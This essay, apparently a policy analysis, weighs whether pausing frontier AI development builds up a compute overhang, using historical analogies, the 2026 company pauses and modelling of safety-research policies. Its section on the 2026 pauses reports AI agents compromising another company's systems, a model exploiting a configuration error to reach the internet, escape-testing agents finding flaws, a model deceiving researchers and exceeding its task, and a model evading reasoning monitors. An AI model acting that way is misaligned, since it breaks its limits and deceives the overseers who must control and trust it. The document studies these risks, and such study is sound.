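This is useful evidence against assuming that pauses normally lead to a full rebound. It is weaker evidence about how often rebounds happen, because Heninger did not report how many externally caused pauses he had found. One partial rebound in three such pauses would suggest a much higher rate than one in a hundred.

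### Why rebounds might be rare, and whether AI is different

Heninger suggested that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar conference in 1975. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled staff, and staff who have changed careers are slow to return. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for an input, that input will improve more slowly too.

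These explanations are less convincing for a leader that pauses alone and voluntarily. The company sets its own restart date, and its competitors keep the field attractive to investors and students. It also buys only a small share of the world's chips, just as the builders of record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines.

A more basic objection, from a reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog, is that AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so little builds up during a pause for developers to use afterwards.

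The land speed record supports this objection, since a car's speed depends heavily on its engine and the one partial rebound came after engines had improved greatly. But a jet-powered car didn't break the record until about five years after jet engines became widely available. Heninger noted that few people were trying and that they had little money, so developers of a more important technology would probably have used the new input sooner.

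For AI, the objection is only partly right. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a little over half of the best models' yearly gains come from better algorithms and data, which extra chips alone would not provide.

### Warships after the naval treaties

A reader commenting on Heninger's post suggested that he had missed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the treaty to limit their fleets and, with a few exceptions, to stop building battleships for ten years. The main powers later extended the halt, but Japan withdrew from the treaty system and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. During the Second World War, the United States built only ten battleships but, by the reader's count, 141 aircraft carriers.

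While the treaties were in force, monoplanes replaced biplanes, engines became more powerful, and pilots learned to attack ships with torpedoes and dive bombs. These changes made carriers more valuable. The reader estimated that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the war, counting a small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one.

Heninger then found estimates of the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. By these estimates, the US Navy grew from just under 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

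A naval-history blogger persuaded Heninger not to trust the naval datasets. They mixed warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no available dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

The main problem is that the surge came with a war, and better data would not solve that. The limits lapsed in 1936, but the large increase in American tonnage came after 1940. The treaties were also only part of the reason the fleet had been small. The United States had left its navy below the permitted size for years, and Congress did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934. The same blogger argued that if there had been neither the treaties nor the war, the country would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945.

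Even with the war approaching, the navies could not use their accumulated technology quickly. Britain and the United States began building new battleships in 1937, but Britain's first entered service in late 1940 and the United States' first in April 1941. The first carrier of the main American wartime class, ordered in 1940, entered service on the last day of 1942. Britain's capacity to make armour plate had also shrunk so much that its navy ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

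The inputs to a paused technology can decline or improve during the pause. Armour plate declined because its makers depended on warship orders, while aircraft improved because their makers had other customers. Chipmakers would resemble the aircraft makers if one AI developer paused, and the armour makers if all of them paused for years.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in early November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, after 34 months.

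| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

During the nuclear testing moratorium, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped test explosions but continued the rest of their weapons programmes. Designers kept working on new weapons that they could not fully test, and engineers developed missiles that needed lighter warheads. By 1961 both countries therefore had a stock of untested designs and factories that could build them.

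The Soviet Union used its stock first because it chose when to end the moratorium. According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its tests that year between 1 September and early November. One was a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as the largest American test. Its designers finished it within months, partly by reusing work from an earlier project.

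The United States also resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, but with small underground tests. It had let its preparations for larger tests lapse and did not start a major series in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet restart. Both countries had accumulated designs, but the Soviet Union gained a head start because it had prepared in secret.

From 1959 to 1962, the Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests, an average of 34.5 a year. That was almost exactly its 1958 rate, so it had made up for the missing years by the end of 1962. The United States averaged 26.5 a year, about a third of its 1958 rate. The comparison with 1958 is imperfect because both countries had hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began. Expectations of another ban may also have encouraged them to test as much as possible in 1962.

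This is the strongest historical example of a pause followed by a burst, though the figures measure activity and are weak evidence of the weapons' quality. Many tests in quick succession can also leave scientists little time to learn from one before preparing the next. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a surge in the number of training runs, which might lead to a smaller surge in capabilities.

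The moratorium also gave France, which had not joined, almost three years to catch up while the leaders paused testing, but this was far too short for a country with a much smaller programme. France exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960 and tested several more before the moratorium ended, but it did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968.

### What the AI companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and reviewed each use separately.

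It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. On 7 August, after tests of its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

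OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted this run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It did not say when the hold on the largest run began. If it began after the July incident, it lasted less than two months.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was continuing smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. In mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since January 2025, according to company figures in a September article by Fortune (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

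A wider pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws and blocked internet access.

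Anthropic slowed some of its work in the same summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research and products |
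| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same work, plus other frontier training after the two-week pause |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Sales and product releases |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Other training and product releases |

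OpenAI also dropped a model it had already trained. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model deceived researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. After cancelling the release, OpenAI could still use what it had learned from training the model.

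### What came out during and after the pauses

OpenAI's product releases hardly slowed. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than a week after OpenAI restarted its largest run. By 8 September, an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in late September, during its wider training pause. It had presumably finished most of the work on them before the pause.

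Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's wider pause. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were also available. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on its index, which combines several benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.

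OpenAI did not clearly lose its position. In September, before the wider pause, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores on Epoch AI's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After the pause, OpenAI and Anthropic still had the two highest-scoring models on that index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

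There is also no clear sign that progress resumed above its old trend. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 13 months later, a gain of roughly 15 points a year. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training, but much of Astra's development came before the pause, so its score is a poor test of what happened after the restart.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index after about 11 weeks, but that gain includes whatever progress OpenAI had already made with GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers saw one large improvement instead of two smaller ones because the company had skipped a release. That is enough to explain the apparently fast gain without assuming that research sped up after the pause.

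Efficiency improved over the same 11 weeks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

OpenAI's weeks of security work evidently fixed some flaws in its research systems, but they did not make its next model clearly better behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra to establish stronger safeguards. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to the system card (OpenAI's safety report) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first OpenAI release to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

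### How much can pauses of weeks show?

The expected effect of such short pauses is tiny. The table assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. The last column shows the difference, just after the restart, between a developer that fully catches up and one that doesn't catch up at all. It is based on the recent rise of 15 points a year on Epoch's index.

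| Length of pause | Extra compute at the restart | Increase in research speed | Difference on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 3% | 1.4% | 0.5 points |
| 2 weeks | 4% | 1.8% | 0.6 points |
| 12 months | 150% | 58% | 15 points |

Even if OpenAI had stopped all progress during both the August and September pauses, the difference would have been about one point on the index. Scores are not precise enough to detect a difference that small, so the 2026 results are equally consistent with a full rebound and with no rebound.

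New safeguards could also cancel out such a small gain. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. If all of a company's compute needed that much extra for monitoring, two to three months of growth in compute would make up for it. As at Asilomar, the work resumed under stricter rules, though the extra compute needed would matter much less after a year's growth.

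The pauses are even weaker evidence of how quickly a rival would catch up with a leader that stopped for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work during the summer, but neither stopped all its research, and both kept releasing new models that Chinese developers could distil. Eleven days is too short for rivals to train new models, attract the leader's customers or start using chips that were only on order when the pause began, but a year-long halt by one company would give them time to do all three.

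## When should a leader spend its lead on safety despite the overhang?

A leader has good reason to pause early if safety research works and no rival can overtake it during the pause. Both conditions are hard to establish, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from later models, and a single company may be only a few weeks ahead.

People who agree that chips and methods accumulate during a pause still give leading developers different advice. Some want them to keep going so that no overhang builds up. Others want them to pause early and put the extra compute into safety research, or to save their lead until stronger models can help with that research.

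### Keeping going so that no stock builds up

Sam Altman made the best-known case for continuing development in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would give people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. He added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that a developer learns less about safety if it stops building them.

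The overhang affects how fast the takeoff would be. According to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at OpenAI thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrives soon and the takeoff is slow. An early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely because it would leave a smaller compute overhang. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies the same reasoning to regulation. It argues that a moratorium on large training runs directly enlarges the overhang, and that developers should give up time before the takeoff to gain time during it.

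Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed a government moratorium partly because she doubted that governments could ever establish a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims. If they could, she thought, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. She also feared that a pause would make sudden jumps in capability more likely. A commenter on the piece who favoured international limits agreed that a fast takeoff becomes more likely if developers stop temporarily and governments then remove all restrictions.

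A voluntary pause by one company doesn't create the danger of tyranny, but another of Belrose's objections still applies. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would stall during a pause because researchers would have no new evidence to disprove plausible but false ideas. This concern is serious for a pause of many years but weaker for a pause of months, because researchers can keep experimenting on existing models. OpenAI, for instance, found new software flaws during its 11-day pause in September 2026.

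In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to long delays for a different reason. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without radically better medicine. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. If a successful launch raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, launching immediately would lengthen their lives on average even at a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone.

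When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in Bostrom's models is usually no more than a few years. Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and is hardly worthwhile if progress is very slow. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Gan notes that Bostrom sees a compute overhang as one way this could happen.

In Bostrom's simplest model, delaying a launch with a 10 per cent risk of failure by a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. At a 75 per cent risk, a reduction of about 0.6 points is enough, because people lose less by postponing a launch that will probably fail. A leader's pause might not make the eventual launch safer, however, if a less careful rival launched first.

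### Would full speed keep the takeoff slow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, that developing AI at full speed would not guarantee gradual progress. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might similarly discover algorithms that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same chips. A modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient.

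They also doubt that a rapid series of stronger models would teach people how to make AI safe. Some steps in alignment research have to follow others, so more researchers or chips cannot replace calendar time.

The efficiency argument shows that developing AI at full speed may not prevent a sudden jump. But a pause could still make the jump larger, since an efficient new algorithm could then run more copies of an AI on a bigger stock of chips. The argument about serial effort better supports a pause, because it gives a reason why researchers might need the extra months.

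Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument hollow because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* makes the same criticism.

In Gan's growth law, the speed of a takeoff depends on how much research compute a laboratory has, whatever the chips did before. Extra chips from new data centres therefore speed up a takeoff just as much as extra chips gained by waiting. Altman could answer that OpenAI would use the new chips immediately, so they would never form an unused stock. That would avoid an overhang in the narrow sense, but the takeoff would be just as fast.

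A commenter on *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* distinguished three ways to reach AGI sooner: cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. The commenter considered cheaper chips more or less inevitable. On that view, higher spending now might leave developers less room to raise spending suddenly later, but it would increase the compute available for any takeoff in the next few years. Someone who wants AGI to arrive while compute is scarce should therefore favour better algorithms and oppose a rapid expansion of chip production.

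### Pausing early and then repeating the normal path

Extra compute makes the takeoff faster only if the leader uses it for capability research. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which most of the extra compute goes to safety. The leader first stops capability research for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken without the pause, at the original speed, so each level of capability arrives exactly a year late.

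Developing stronger models then takes a much smaller share of the leader's compute than before. In Gan's scenario, the leader has four times as much compute after a year, so one eighth of its chips equals half of its original stock. The leader can use the other seven eighths for safety research.

The table compares how the leader uses compute at full speed and under two versions of the policy. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the shorter version meets his safety limit with the least sacrifice.

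| Policy and period | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, months 0–18 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| One-year pause, months 0–12 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One-year pause, months 12–30 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Shorter pause, months 0–7.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shorter pause, months 7.5–25.5 | 21% | 40% | 39% |

The policy would still work if compute grew more slowly than Gan assumes. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the leader would need a fifth of its compute to repeat the path after a year, leaving the rest for other work.

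Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. After t months of safety research, the fraction of later hazard that remains is

e^(−0.086 × a × y × t), where y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, y is the laboratory's learning speed relative to its speed at the usual 5 per cent share, and a is the productivity of the research relative to Gan's central assumption. When a is 1 and the share is 5 per cent, hazard halves about every eight months. Putting all compute into safety raises the share 20-fold but speeds up learning only 2.7-fold, so hazard halves every 2.9 months.

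### How productive safety research would have to be

Gan asks when a laboratory could keep two promises at once. The first is that the combined hazard from three leading companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which corresponds to a 4.8 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival with a 12-month catch-up time cannot overtake the laboratory.

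Without any safety research, keeping the final model in use would create a hazard about 57 times the permitted level. The laboratory therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At Gan's central value for productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if all compute goes to safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a normal takeoff and 12 for the delay. For any policy to meet both the hazard limit and the deadline, productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, of Gan's central value.

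Learn-then-replay needs more than this minimum because some compute has to go to capability research and each new step creates its own hazard. Both promises hold if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 per cent of its central value. At exactly 69 per cent, the risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 per cent. Gan compares this with a 75 per cent risk at full speed, but that figure is for the central productivity. The full-speed risk would be higher at the lower productivity, so the comparison understates the policy's benefit.

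The next table applies Gan's equations to several levels of productivity and leaves the underlying danger of the models unchanged.

| Productivity relative to Gan's central value | Risk at full speed | Risk with a one-year pause and repeated path |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 2% |
| 69% | 88% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 22% |
| 25% | 98% | 67% |
| 0% | over 99% | over 99% |

The policy still helps a great deal if safety research is half as productive as in the central case, although it breaks the monthly limit. If safety research doesn't work, the policy achieves almost nothing. The leader would then have given up a year of its lead without gaining any protection or even passing through dangerous levels more quickly.

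Gan derived the central value, 8 per cent, from an AI Futures Project estimate rather than from research results. The project had judged that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the risk of a takeoff from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause without compute growth and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The 8 per cent figure therefore follows from the project's optimism about safety work and is not independent evidence for it.

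The policy also assumes that what researchers learn from the first model fully protects later ones. A method for detecting deception in one model, for example, might fail on a successor that reasons differently. If half of what researchers learned became useless by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay would need productivity above Gan's central value to keep both promises.

A laboratory doing so much safety research might also keep advancing its capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as capability research does. If so, putting all compute into safety would advance capabilities as much as putting 20 per cent into capability research. Under the square-root rule, capabilities would then advance at nearly two-thirds of their normal speed. The ratio might not hold when safety takes such a high share of compute, but the leader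 would need to check whether its pause was holding capabilities back.

The one-year version would also leave customers without service until month 30, and Gan estimates that they would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. A company that depends on revenue could hardly afford such a delay. The shorter version reduces customers' loss to 4.1 per cent but still provides no service for seven and a half months. It also leaves an 8 per cent risk at the central productivity, compared with 2 per cent for the one-year version.

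### Saving the lead for stronger models

AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late in the takeoff. It argues that going too fast is riskier then, and that extra time is more valuable because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. A constant limit on research compute adds most of the extra time while AI capabilities are still low, which the project considers too early.

The project therefore prefers a limit on each company's monthly risk, which independent assessors would estimate. A company could advance quickly while its models were fairly safe and slow down when they became more dangerous. It could also meet the limit by withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but less efficient design.

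Another of its proposals would allow companies to use AI models for AI research only if the models had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research most when models are improving fastest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself.

Bostrom also favours a late pause in many cases, with developers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Altman also wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI developers may need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. Someone can therefore support full speed now and still favour spending a lead on safety later.

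Saving the lead for later has practical risks. The AI Futures Project warns that a government waiting for AI to automate coding might change its mind, or recognise the moment only after developers had passed more dangerous milestones. Starting early would also give companies and regulators practice at slowing down. The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI automates coding, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether it should begin now.

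Gan tested whether better research late in the takeoff would justify waiting to pause. He moved a 12-month pause to different dates within an 18-month takeoff and had the laboratory follow the rest of its normal path afterwards. During the pause, all the compute normally used for capability research went to safety. Risk without the pause was always 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk with an immediate pause | Risk with the best start |
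|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

More productive research later isn't enough to justify delaying the pause, even if productivity triples. Knowledge from an early pause protects the whole takeoff, and the laboratory pauses while its model is still relatively safe. Delaying has a clear advantage only when research improves and much of the early knowledge also loses its value, and that advantage is only about three percentage points. A much larger rise in productivity could change the result.

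How the leader restarts also affects the risk. In a similar scenario, Gan's laboratory pauses in month 1.5 and then resumes with its full research share, so the takeoff is faster than normal. The risk is 20 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when the laboratory pauses immediately and then repeats its normal path. A faster takeoff means fewer months with dangerous models, but it also leaves less time for safety research between models. When that research works, losing this time can add more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

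The case for waiting is stronger in a slow takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader whose rival country keeps racing. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the leader's best time to pause from the beginning to month 14.8. A leader should spend its lead early if it expects a short takeoff, but could reasonably hold some of it back if it expects a long one.

### What happens when a rival keeps racing

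The tests of timing above involve only one laboratory, apart from the comparison of 18-month and 36-month takeoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a rival country that starts six months behind, needs 12 months to catch a halted leader and never slows down. The rival's safety research produces half as much knowledge per month as the leader's. Global risk is the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

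The table's middle column is for the case where the first country to complete its takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to intervene. The last column is for the case where both takeoffs run to completion and each remains dangerous until it ends.

| What the leader does | Global risk if the first to finish ends both dangers | Global risk if both takeoffs continue |
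|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Moves customer compute to safety until safety has 25% | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Under the first assumption, the early pause with safety research works best, and the two rules that slow the leader late make matters worse. The late rules do lower the risk from the leader's own models. Without a rival, the monthly limit would reduce that risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the restriction to older models would reduce it to 68 per cent. But both rules also give the rival time to narrow the gap when both countries have very capable models. The rival's contribution to global risk rises from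 13 percentage points at full speed to 47 under the monthly limit and 36 under the restriction to older models.

This is a strong objection to rules based only on the leader's own risk, but a weaker one to the AI Futures Project's full proposal, which would relax the risk limit if China sped up. Gan tested particular versions of the late rules against a rival whose behaviour never changes. A limit that also depended on the rival's progress might do better.

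The early pause also uses up the leader's entire lead, because the rival catches up just as the leader restarts. The earlier comparison of American and Chinese compute suggested a catch-up time of eight or nine months, so a 12-month pause could let China overtake. In Gan's model, slowing the rival's catch-up by halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends the longest safe pause to 15.2 months and lowers global risk from 29 to 18 per cent.

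The results change if the first country to finish does not end the danger from the other. The pause then leaves a 94 per cent risk, compared with 99 per cent at full speed. The late rules no longer raise global risk, because it is already 99 per cent without them. The best policy in the table is the steady slowdown that uses 5 per cent of compute for capabilities, which still leaves an 86 per cent risk.

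The first assumption requires the winner to be willing and able to neutralise another country's AI without causing a disaster. An advanced AI might make this possible through better defences, but a rival government could regard any attempt to control its systems as an attack. Nobody knows how likely this is to work, so the 29 per cent figure is best read as the result if it always succeeds.

Sharing safety research would make a leader's pause more useful if both takeoffs continued. If the rival's own safety research were as productive as the leader's, global risk after the pause would fall from 94 to 62 per cent. If the rival instead adopted half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own, the risk would fall to 47 per cent. A leader that spends its lead on safety would therefore do better to publish whatever safety research it can without helping rivals advance capabilities.

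### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend explicitly on its lead when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages risks from more capable models. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

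This makes some sense under Gan's model, where a long pause is most useful to a leader that nobody can overtake. But the top companies were so close together in 2026 that it was often unclear who was ahead, so such a condition would rarely require any of them to pause. If they all adopted it, each could cite the others as a reason to continue, even though as a group they were months ahead of China.

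A company with a small lead could still pause briefly, since an equally equipped competitor six weeks behind would need at least five weeks to catch up. If the company spent those five weeks using all its compute for safety research, it would remove about 24 per cent of the hazard from its own later models, assuming the central productivity. The competitor's models would become safer only if the competitor used the results. Lacking a significant lead is therefore a good reason not to pause alone for a year, but a weaker reason not to pause at all. Anthropic itself paused some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

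### When spending the lead makes sense

How the leader uses the compute it frees may matter as much as how long it pauses. At Gan's central estimate of productivity, a year in which all compute serves customers would remove about 40 per cent of later hazard, because he assumes that developers still learn something from studying their deployed models. Moving the capability researchers' compute to safety would remove about 89 per cent. Moving the customers' compute as well would raise that only to 94 per cent, so a company could keep much of its income while doing most of the useful safety work.

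A coordinated pause by the leading American companies early in a short takeoff has the strongest support, provided they use the freed compute for safety and don't restart at full speed. They should also be able to end the pause early if safety work produces little or a rival approaches faster than expected. A company acting alone has less time for a pause. The table lists the main conditions.

| Condition | Favours spending the lead | Opposes spending the lead |
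|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time | The nearest rival needs longer than the planned pause | A domestic competitor could draw level within weeks |
| Productivity of safety work | A few months of research greatly reduce later risk, and the results carry over to stronger models | Research achieves little, or its results apply only to current models |
| Timing | The takeoff is just beginning and existing models are still relatively safe | The leader's models are already very dangerous, and a rival could soon reach the same level |
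| Takeoff speed | The takeoff would be short, with little time for research between models | The takeoff would last years, so the leader could wait for better research models |
| Use of the freed compute | Most of it goes to safety research, during the pause and after the restart | It serves only customers, goes to a rival, or makes the takeoff as fast as possible |

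## Can a pause be arranged so that less builds up?

A leader that pauses alone can make its lead last longer and restart gradually, but it can't stop the world's chips from accumulating. That would require a limit on chip building, which several governments would have to agree to. Some proposed agreements restrict only new methods, some restrict only chips, and the strictest restrict both.

### Making the lead last longer

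If less of the leader's work leaks to rivals, they take longer to catch up, so the leader can pause for longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the effect for a country whose rival is six months behind. The longest safe pause in the table is the longest the country can pause without being overtaken. The risks are calculated on the assumption that the first country to complete its takeoff also ends the danger from the other.

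| Change to the rival | Longest safe pause | Global risk after a pause of that length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| It learns from the leader at half the rate | 15.2 months | 18% |

Security and limits on distillation slow the rival's learning, while export controls on chips mainly slow its own research. The table doesn't show that security is the better investment, because the changes differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate their costs. In his simpler catch-up formula, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the rival's own research adds about 0.6 months. That result assumes a six-month raw lead. With a four-month raw lead and the same 12-month catch-up time, the rival would depend more on diffusion, so a 10 per cent cut in diffusion would add about 0.8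 months, and the same cut in the rival's own research would add 0.4.

Halving diffusion would be difficult. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says he assumes Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, though he acknowledges there is little public information about this. Some diffusion doesn't require spying, since everyone could see that Anthropic had invested heavily in coding agents and that this was paying off. A company that pauses alone can't stop rivals from learning from other leading developers, so rules that cover all leading developers would achieve more.

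### Limiting the reserve and restarting in steps

Kokotajlo suggests a rule that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. Leading developers would use 20 per cent of their compute for research and training, which he thinks now take about half, and the other 80 per cent to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and Gan's square-root rule gives 37 per cent. Officials could enforce the limit fairly easily because they would only need to know what kind of work each data centre was doing.

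A rule could cut the share of a developer's compute used for research from 50 to 20 per cent. If the rule ended, the developer could return to 50 per cent, but its research compute would rise only 2.5-fold, however long the rule had lasted. Under a fixed cap on the number of research chips, the reserve of compute that could be switched to research would grow every year. The drawback of limiting the share is that research compute keeps growing while the rule is in force. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the developer would have as much research compute after 12 months as it had before the rule.

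Governments could also make it harder to switch chips back. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for equipment that would restrict existing data centres to serving customers. Such equipment would make a pause more credible but slow the leader's response to a rival.

A leader that stops all capability research can limit how fast it restarts. The next table assumes that the leader pauses for a year, that its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and that half its compute went to capability research before the pause. A value of 1 means as much research compute as before the pause.

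| Months since the pause began | Research compute if limits end at once | Research compute if limits rise in steps | Share of all compute under the stepped limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 15 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 21 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 24 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50% |

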